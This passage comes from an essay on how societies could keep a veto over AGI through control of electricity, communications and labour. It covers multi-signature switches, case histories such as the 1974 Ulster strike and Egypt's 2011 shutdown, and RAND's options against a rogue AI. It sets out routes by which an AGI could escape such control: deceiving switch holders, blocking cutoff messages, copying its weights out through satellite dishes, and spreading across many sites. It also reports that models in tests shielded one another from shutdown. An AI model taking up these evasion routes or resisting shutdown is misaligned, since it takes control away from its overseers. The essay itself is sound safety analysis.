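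PJM's penalty relies on the user wanting to keep its connection. It could work on an AGI that expects to need the grid for years, but not on one that needs only five more days of electricity to finish its plan. To stop that AGI, the operator itself would have to open the switch and cut the power.

The federal government can also order power plants to run, which weakens a generating company's veto. If a company tried to stop the computing project by shutting down its plant, the energy secretary might declare an emergency and order the plant to stay open. On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court limited this power, ruling that the Department of Energy had lacked authority to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its retirement date. The court called the emergency power a "limited backstop mechanism". The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into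 2027* (2026) reports that the department issued a new emergency order for the same plant two months later.

### Splitting control of a switch

A grid operator with a veto is itself a single point of control. The AGI could bribe, deceive or threaten the person at the switch, and that person could also misuse the veto. One remedy is to require several people to act together.

The American armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain of its components, and each must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both.

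Two operators are much harder for an AGI to win over than one, but only if they judge independently. If both relied on the same screen and the AGI controlled what it displayed, it could deceive both at once. The two-person rule also doesn't divide the decision to launch. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the officers' job is to carry out a valid order, so the rule protects against a rogue officer much better than against a rogue president.

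Cryptography can extend the idea to any number of people. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among n holders so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while any group smaller than k learns nothing about it.

For k = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. One holder receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. A single holder can't, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. For k = 3 the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.)

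In Shamir's method, whoever puts the key back together could keep it. A threshold signature avoids this risk because the whole key never has to exist in one place. Each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and any k parts combine into a valid one. A small computer in the substation's switch checks the signature and closes the circuit only if the signature is valid.

In the region, the five holders might be the grid operator, a court, the hospitals, parliament and B. If the project needs three signatures, no single holder can connect it, and A gains nothing by capturing the grid operator alone. But the holders' independence matters more than their number. If parliament appoints the judges and the head of the grid operator, a faction that controls parliament may control three signatures.

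### Switching on and switching off

If connecting the project requires four of five signatures, any two holders can block it. But if disconnecting it also requires four, two holders who side with A could keep the power on against the wishes of the other three.

The number of signatures needed for a cutoff should therefore be chosen separately. Suppose A has a 10% chance of winning over each of the five holders, and a holder who is won over won't sign a justified cutoff. Suppose also that on another occasion each holder has a 10% chance of signing a cutoff by mistake, and that all these chances are independent.

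| Signatures needed to cut the power | Chance that A can prevent a justified cutoff | Chance of a mistaken cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

For a hospital, a mistaken cutoff is the greater danger, so cutting its power should take four or five signatures. A computing project can usually survive a few hours without power, so two may be enough. Any two holders could then end the project after it had started, just as they could have blocked it beforehand. Reconnecting it would again take four signatures, since otherwise its supporters could switch it straight back on. The project would need its own switch, because a switch for the whole grid would also cut off the hospitals.

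Minuteman's designers similarly required more people to start an immediate launch than to stop a doubtful one. Normally two control centres have to send the launch command. If only one does, the missiles wait for a set time, during which another centre can cancel the launch.

If a power cutoff depends on a message, an AGI could prevent it by blocking the message. A computing project's permission to draw power can instead expire every day unless four holders renew it. If the AGI then cuts the holders' communications, the renewal doesn't arrive and the project loses its electricity. An ordinary network fault would have the same effect, which is acceptable for a computing project but not for a hospital. The Texas rule on connections to existing power plants has the opposite default: if the commission fails to decide, the connection is approved.

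The internet already depends on a system of this kind. Its directory of names, which turns a web address into the location of a computer, carries digital signatures that expire. ICANN keeps the master key in secure hardware at two American sites and uses it about four times a year to prepare the next few months' signatures. At each site, seven volunteers from different countries guard access to the hardware, and normally at least three of them have to take part. If too few took part for long enough, the signatures would expire, and computers that check them would reject the directory's answers. Physical controls like these can sometimes be bypassed. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one of these signing sessions, and a locksmith drilled the safe open. An AGI with a few robots and heavy cable might similarly bypass a substation switch.

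## How the infrastructure veto is evaded, lost or abused

### The strike of 1974

In January 1974 a power-sharing government took office in Northern Ireland. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant and want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, governed with nationalists, who are mostly Catholic and want a united Ireland. The government lasted less than five months. On 14 May the regional Assembly defeated a motion against power-sharing by 44 votes to 28, and the Ulster Workers' Council announced a general strike for the next day.

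*Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, Melaugh's day-by-day account, reports that many people went to work on the first morning. But four-hour power cuts had begun at seven, and by lunchtime several large factories had closed for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers Council strike*. Loyalist paramilitaries blocked roads with hijacked vehicles and threatened people who tried to work. By the sixth day the power stations were producing about a third of their normal output.

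The state owned the electricity service, and technicians in the power stations opposed the strike. But the stations couldn't run normally without their manual workers, and on the fourth day ministers learned that the Army could not run them alone. Britain sent 500 more soldiers, who could clear roads but not run the stations. So the workers and the strike's organisers decided how much electricity people got, even though the government had legal control of it.

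The strikers chose to reduce the electricity supply instead of stopping it. The council published a list of essential services that could carry on and issued permits for petrol. This probably helped the strike last, since closing the hospitals would have lost it support. On 27 May the Army took over 21 petrol stations. In the first few hours it moved less fuel than the strikers had, according to the socialist group Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014). The council answered that Ballylumford, the largest power station, would close at midnight and that the Army could supply the bread and milk too. The head of the government resigned the next day, and power-sharing ended after a two-week strike.

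Everyone else suffered the consequences. Farmers dumped milk they couldn't deliver, and petrol pumps stood idle for much of each day. The authorities asked people to use the telephone only in emergencies. When gas pressure fell around Belfast, households had to turn off their supply at the mains. Catholics who supported the government lost their electricity along with the Protestants who wanted to bring it down.

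Many voters supported the strikers. In the British general election that February, opponents of the deal had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats with 51% of the vote. But the Assembly was also elected, and it had just voted the other way. Power-sharing was meant to protect a minority from a majority that had governed alone for fifty years, and the power cuts removed that protection. The workers never had to show that the policy they stopped was harmful. Five people who hold the switch for A's computing project could likewise use it to bring down a parliament if it also controls the city's power.

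Loyalists tried the same thing in 1977 and failed. According to CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict, the Ballylumford workers refused several times to join, despite great pressure. Other reasons for the failure included a better-prepared British government and less fear among Protestants that Britain would leave.

In both years the outcome depended heavily on whether a small group of workers would do their jobs. An AGI able to run a power station could have supplied the skills the Army lacked in 1974, or the cooperation that workers refused the organisers in 1977. The strike is therefore weaker evidence for an infrastructure veto over AGIs than it first appears, because the veto came from human labour.

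### Data centres that make their own power

Northern Ireland's government could not build a second electricity system in two weeks, but data centre developers with a few years' notice can build their own, and many in the United States plan to.

Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, identified 59 American data centres whose developers intend to generate about 90 gigawatts of their own power, more than a quarter of the country's planned data centre capacity. Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects. Developers announced 92% of the 90 gigawatts after the start of 2025, and only about 2 gigawatts were running by mid-2026, three-quarters of it at the two Colossus sites near Memphis.

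Other counts differ because they measure different things. Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counts gas plants that mainly supply data centres, whether or not they are on the same site. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) covers only gas, but worldwide. Enverus, an energy data firm, forecasts what developers will actually build.

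| Count | What it covers | Planned or forecast | Running or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | On-site power at US data centres | About 90 GW | 2 GW running, 1.1 GW under construction |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants mainly for data centres | 189 GW | 16.9 GW under construction |
| Bloomberg, March 2026 | On-site gas power worldwide | About 114 GW | 2 GW running, 7.5 GW under construction |
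| Enverus | US data centre demand met by on-site power, 2026–30 | 22.5 GW | Not given |

Far more capacity is planned than is likely to be built soon. More than half of the data centre projects Martos tracks have not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and the leading turbine makers have waiting lists of several years. Enverus forecasts a quarter of Thomas's total, which would still be about 36% of all the data centre capacity the country adds by 2030.

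A grid operator's veto over very large projects is strong now but will probably weaken as data centres generate more of their own power. In mid-2026, all the on-site power running at American data centres could have supplied a twentieth of A's 40-gigawatt project. If Enverus's forecast is right, new on-site supply could cover more than half of the project by 2030.

Most of these developers are trying to avoid a long wait for a grid connection rather than a veto. A connection can take seven years in northern Virginia, and Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 billion a year for each gigawatt. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Virginia site that has run entirely on its own eight gas turbines since September 2025, after the local utility said it would have to wait many years. But Thomas suggests that Texas's law on cutting off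 large users may also have encouraged developers to build their own plants. People will spend more on avoiding an operator's veto if they expect the operator to use it more often.

A gas plant still depends on a pipeline. To produce 40 gigawatts, engines that turn 40% of the gas's energy into electricity would burn about 220 million cubic metres a day, roughly 7% of American gas production. One day's reserve, stored as liquefied gas, would fill about two large tankers, so whoever controls the pipeline could stop the project almost as quickly as a grid operator could. In 2026 New Mexico blocked a pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt plant at a site that OpenAI and Oracle plan to use, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

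Other sources of electricity would leave outsiders with less control. A nuclear reactor runs for eighteen months or more between refuellings. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying 40 gigawatts around the clock would take roughly 4,000 square kilometres of them, plus batteries for the night, and nobody could build that in secret. Outsiders could refuse the land or the permits, but once the panels were working, outsiders would have no fuel supply to cut.

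### Satellites and the Crimean coast

Satellites offer a similar way around a cut cable. When most of Sudan lost its mobile networks in February 2024, people paid to use smuggled dishes for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Iran's government cut off the internet during protests in January 2026, and some people sent out videos over Starlink while the authorities jammed the signal and searched for dishes.

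A satellite dish might upload 20 megabits a second. At that speed, an AGI whose weights take up one terabyte could send out a complete copy of itself in less than five days, or in about 11 hours with ten dishes. To isolate a data centre, a society therefore has to look for dishes on the roof as well as cut the cables. Instead of looking for dishes, it can ask the satellite company to refuse the connection, but this gives the company a veto of its own.

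In 2022, SpaceX had to decide whether to use such a veto. Ukrainian forces planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones guided through Starlink. In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, leaving the drones without a connection. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that coverage there had never been on. The Ukrainians had thought it was, and when they learned otherwise, they asked Musk to enable it. He refused because he feared a much larger war.

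The correction matters for judging Musk, since refusing to extend a service is different from sabotaging an operation in progress. It matters less for the question of who had the power, because in either version one businessman decided whether an attack in somebody else's war could go ahead, without needing an elected government's approval. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody could have overruled him in time if he was wrong.

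In 2025, Reuters reported a separate incident from September 2022. Its sources said Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A private holder of the veto can be useful because it doesn't take orders from the ruler, as in Iran. But SpaceX now develops AI models too, so it competes with other AI developers whose satellite links it could cut.

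### When the ruler holds the switch

The Egyptian government used its control of communication to protect itself. On 25 January 2011, large protests began against Hosni Mubarak, president for almost thirty years. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, Egypt's main internet providers took about a quarter of an hour to withdraw nearly all their routes, the announcements that other networks use to reach them. Mobile phone companies suspended calls the same day. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to obey the government's order.

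Egypt had several internet providers, some of them foreign-owned, but they all needed licences from the same state, which could give them all the same order. Counting companies would therefore have overstated how divided control was. One smaller provider, Noor, stayed online until 31 January, perhaps because the stock exchange used it.

The shutdown did not save Mubarak, who resigned on 11 February, nine days after service came back on 2 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that the blackout spread the protests, because people who couldn't follow events from home went out to see for themselves and gathered in many more places. It's hard to separate this effect from everything else that happened on 28 January, a Friday for which the organisers had already planned large demonstrations.

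Other governments still shut down the internet. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A future ruler like Mubarak could also use the switches that a society builds to restrain its AGIs. Separate switches for data centres would reduce this danger as well.

The same kind of power exists between countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs domestic laws and agencies that are up to the task, so having a hub on its territory isn't enough.

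The main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, after American pressure and under European Union rules, it disconnected Iranian banks, which made it difficult even for willing customers to pay Iran. China and Russia have since built their own messaging systems, which are much smaller than SWIFT but show that using a chokepoint gives others a reason to leave it.

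An AGI could also be at the hub. Suppose people let A run the region's payments because it does so cheaply and well. The region would still have its veto over A's electricity, but A could now block nearly anything people tried to buy. It could also see who was buying parts for a new switch at the substation and block the wages of the people who would operate it.

### One cut that causes another

Power stations need communication links to coordinate, and communication links need power. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) shows mathematically why this is dangerous. Take a network whose nodes are connected at random, with k links each on average, and remove nodes at random. A large connected part survives as long as the share of nodes remaining is above

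1/k.

Now take two such networks, and suppose that each node in one fails if its partner in the other fails. A removal in the first network disables nodes in the second, which disables more in the first, and so on. A large working part survives only if the share remaining after the initial removal is above about

2.46/k.

A random network with four links per node can lose almost 75% of its nodes before it falls apart. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse abruptly after one of them loses about 39%. Real grids are not random, and many of their parts have batteries or can run alone for a while, so these exact thresholds don't apply to them. The collapse is also less sudden when the networks depend less on each other.

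Texas experienced such a loop during the winter storm of February 2021. Utilities ordering blackouts to save the grid also cut power to some of the gas wells and compressors that supplied the power stations, partly because the owners had not registered these gas facilities as critical. The power stations then received less gas and generated less electricity.

A cut can also hinder the people who are supposed to reverse it. On 8 July 2022 a mistake during an upgrade took down the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecom company with more than 12 million customers. Card payments failed across the country, and many people couldn't call emergency services. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to reach their equipment and one another, and the company had to send some of them SIM cards from competitors. It took about 14 hours to find the cause.

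If people disconnect a whole city to stop A, they may lose the water pumps and the phones they need to organise the next step. A's data centre has its own generators and could be the last building in the city with power. A would not find a threat to disconnect the city very believable.

An intruder who takes over a grid's control software can also use the switches against the people who installed them. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. If software had replaced those staff, the grid would cost less to run, but power would be harder to restore after an attack.

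### What an AGI would need to run without people

Besides cutting electricity, people could stop maintaining the machines, as the Ulster workers did. How long this would remain a threat depends on how soon an AGI could do without human labour.

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), Neyer, a former Google engineer who worked on data centre reliability, argues that an AGI would be much more fragile than theorists assume. Its parts break in ways it can't fully predict, and people replace them. If it harmed those people, or the distant factories that make the parts, it might destroy itself by accident, so looking after humans could be its safest strategy. Neyer says that a person can easily reseat an optical cable, but getting a robot to do it reliably is extremely hard. He suggests watching for a sealed data centre that repairs itself without human help.

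While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Roughly 200 came from faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost about 8% of its chips a year, and half of them after eight years. Many were probably less serious, but pumps, fans, cables and transformers also fail. An AGI with reliable power and a large store of spare parts might run for years without human repairs, though with declining capacity.

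Making new chips would be far harder. The most advanced ones depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, each with about 100,000 parts. Those machines need mirrors, lasers and very pure chemicals from other specialised suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Even if an AGI could design all this equipment, it would still need physical labour to mine the quartz and build the factories.

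Robots would have to do that physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, compared with about 3.6 billion human workers worldwide. Most of those robots are fixed in place and repeat one task. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that once AI has automated all mental work, robots and the factories that make them could plausibly reproduce themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster later on.

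If their number doubled every year, 4.7 million capable robots would match the number of human workers in nine and a half years. An AGI would need far fewer, since its economy wouldn't have to feed or entertain billions of people. If 50 million were enough, reaching that number would take about three and a half years. But nobody knows how few workers could keep chip production going, and the robots in this calculation would have to be much more versatile than those in factories now.

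By these estimates, therefore, human labour would remain indispensable for perhaps several years after AGI arrives. Some people who replied to Neyer question how much that would help. The AI researcher Richard Ngo grants that the argument counts against killing humans suddenly, but not against automating their work gradually. He adds that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them well. Neyer answers that an AGI could hardly enslave everyone without a single world government, because people in free countries would keep attacking its hardware. This is another reason to avoid a singleton, although an AGI could also pay its workers until it no longer needed them.

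An AGI that no longer needed anyone would be in the position of the self-sufficient AGI that gets 95 of the 100 units in Nash's model. People might still be able to switch off the infrastructure they control, but the AGI would have no reason to connect its machines to it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AGI planning it, through a long series of ordinary decisions that each look sensible to whoever makes them.

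Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, purchases and laws. But institutions also depend on people to do the work. A company that treats its staff terribly loses them, and a state that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think this dependence has done much to keep institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that AI would remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar point about coups, but the loss that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe could happen without anyone seizing power.

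Taxes illustrate this. The US federal government gets more than 80% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on workers. If half the workers strike for a year, the state loses 40 units, and its officials have to take the strikers' demands seriously. If AI companies later do nearly all the work and taxes on wages bring in only 5 units, the same strike costs the state 2.5 units. Officials would then have more reason to worry about the companies leaving than about the strike.

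Losses in one area would make losses in the others harder to resist. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. AI systems that write most of the news and entertainment could make the change seem natural. People might object at every stage but have less and less to bargain with.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue, which often pay little attention to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a democracy long before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. Another objection is that people would keep the vote and could own shares in the AI companies, and that loyal AI advisers would warn them while they could still act. This objection is strong for a country that spreads ownership widely before wages collapse. It's weaker for people in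 countries without an AI industry, who would have neither the shares nor a vote where the companies are based.

Several competing AGIs would not prevent gradual disempowerment and might speed it up. If A's controller keeps human engineers in the control room and B's doesn't, B can cut its costs and react faster. A's controller then has to remove its engineers too or lose customers. The region may still have three AGIs, a public grid operator and a rule that five people must agree before the power goes on, but with all five relying on an AGI to interpret the meter readings.

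### Stopping an AI that has already spread

The Ulster strikers knew which power stations supplied the factories, but nobody would have such clear knowledge of what to shut down if an AGI had copied itself around the world. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American officials first had to establish who was behind a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If they had blamed another country, they might have cut the wrong links or started a war.

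Even the developers of today's strongest AI systems can't simply unplug them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs on many at once. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with another AI watching for signs of trouble. Software can react much faster than a committee, but this arrangement would put an AI in charge of shutdowns, which is worrying because models in tests have protected one another from being shut down.

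The more sites an AGI runs on, the less likely people are to cut off all of them. If they can cut off each site with 99% reliability and failures are independent, they have about a 90% chance of cutting off all the sites when there are ten. With 1,000 sites, the chance is about 0.004%, and an average of ten would survive. Ten small sites couldn't carry on a 40-gigawatt project, so the cutoff would still stop the policy. But they might be enough for the AGI to copy itself again later.

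*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread this far and threatened humanity. The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines without a blast on the ground.

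A single nuclear detonation would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Many computers might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold. The electricity grid might fail, and people would need it to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and respond. Vermeer adds that if the authorities know where the AI is running, cutting power to its data centre cluster or region would probably be better.

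Vermeer next considers three ways to shut down the internet. The largest network companies could withdraw their routes, as Egypt's providers did. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Alternatively, the government could take control of the 12 organisations that run the central servers of the internet's address directory. Nine are in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. An AI could get around this by using numerical addresses, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

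The third method is to physically disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables, which would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private lines. An AI might also find new routes through machines it controlled. A shutdown would interrupt banking, public safety and the control of other infrastructure, and at best it would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy without the internet to help them organise.

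Vermeer's last option was to use other software against the rogue AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another kind, itself an AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But an AI independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might be hard to control afterwards, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it lose. Vermeer thinks these tools look more promising than the other two options, though they are highly speculative.

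The study concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, so preventing such a crisis is essential. It also recommends that governments plan together beforehand, because coordinated local and national action could succeed where a desperate act by one country would fail. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so the conclusion about existing tools does not apply to an AGI that still runs in a few known places. An infrastructure veto could work against that AGI if the switches and the agreement to use them already existed.
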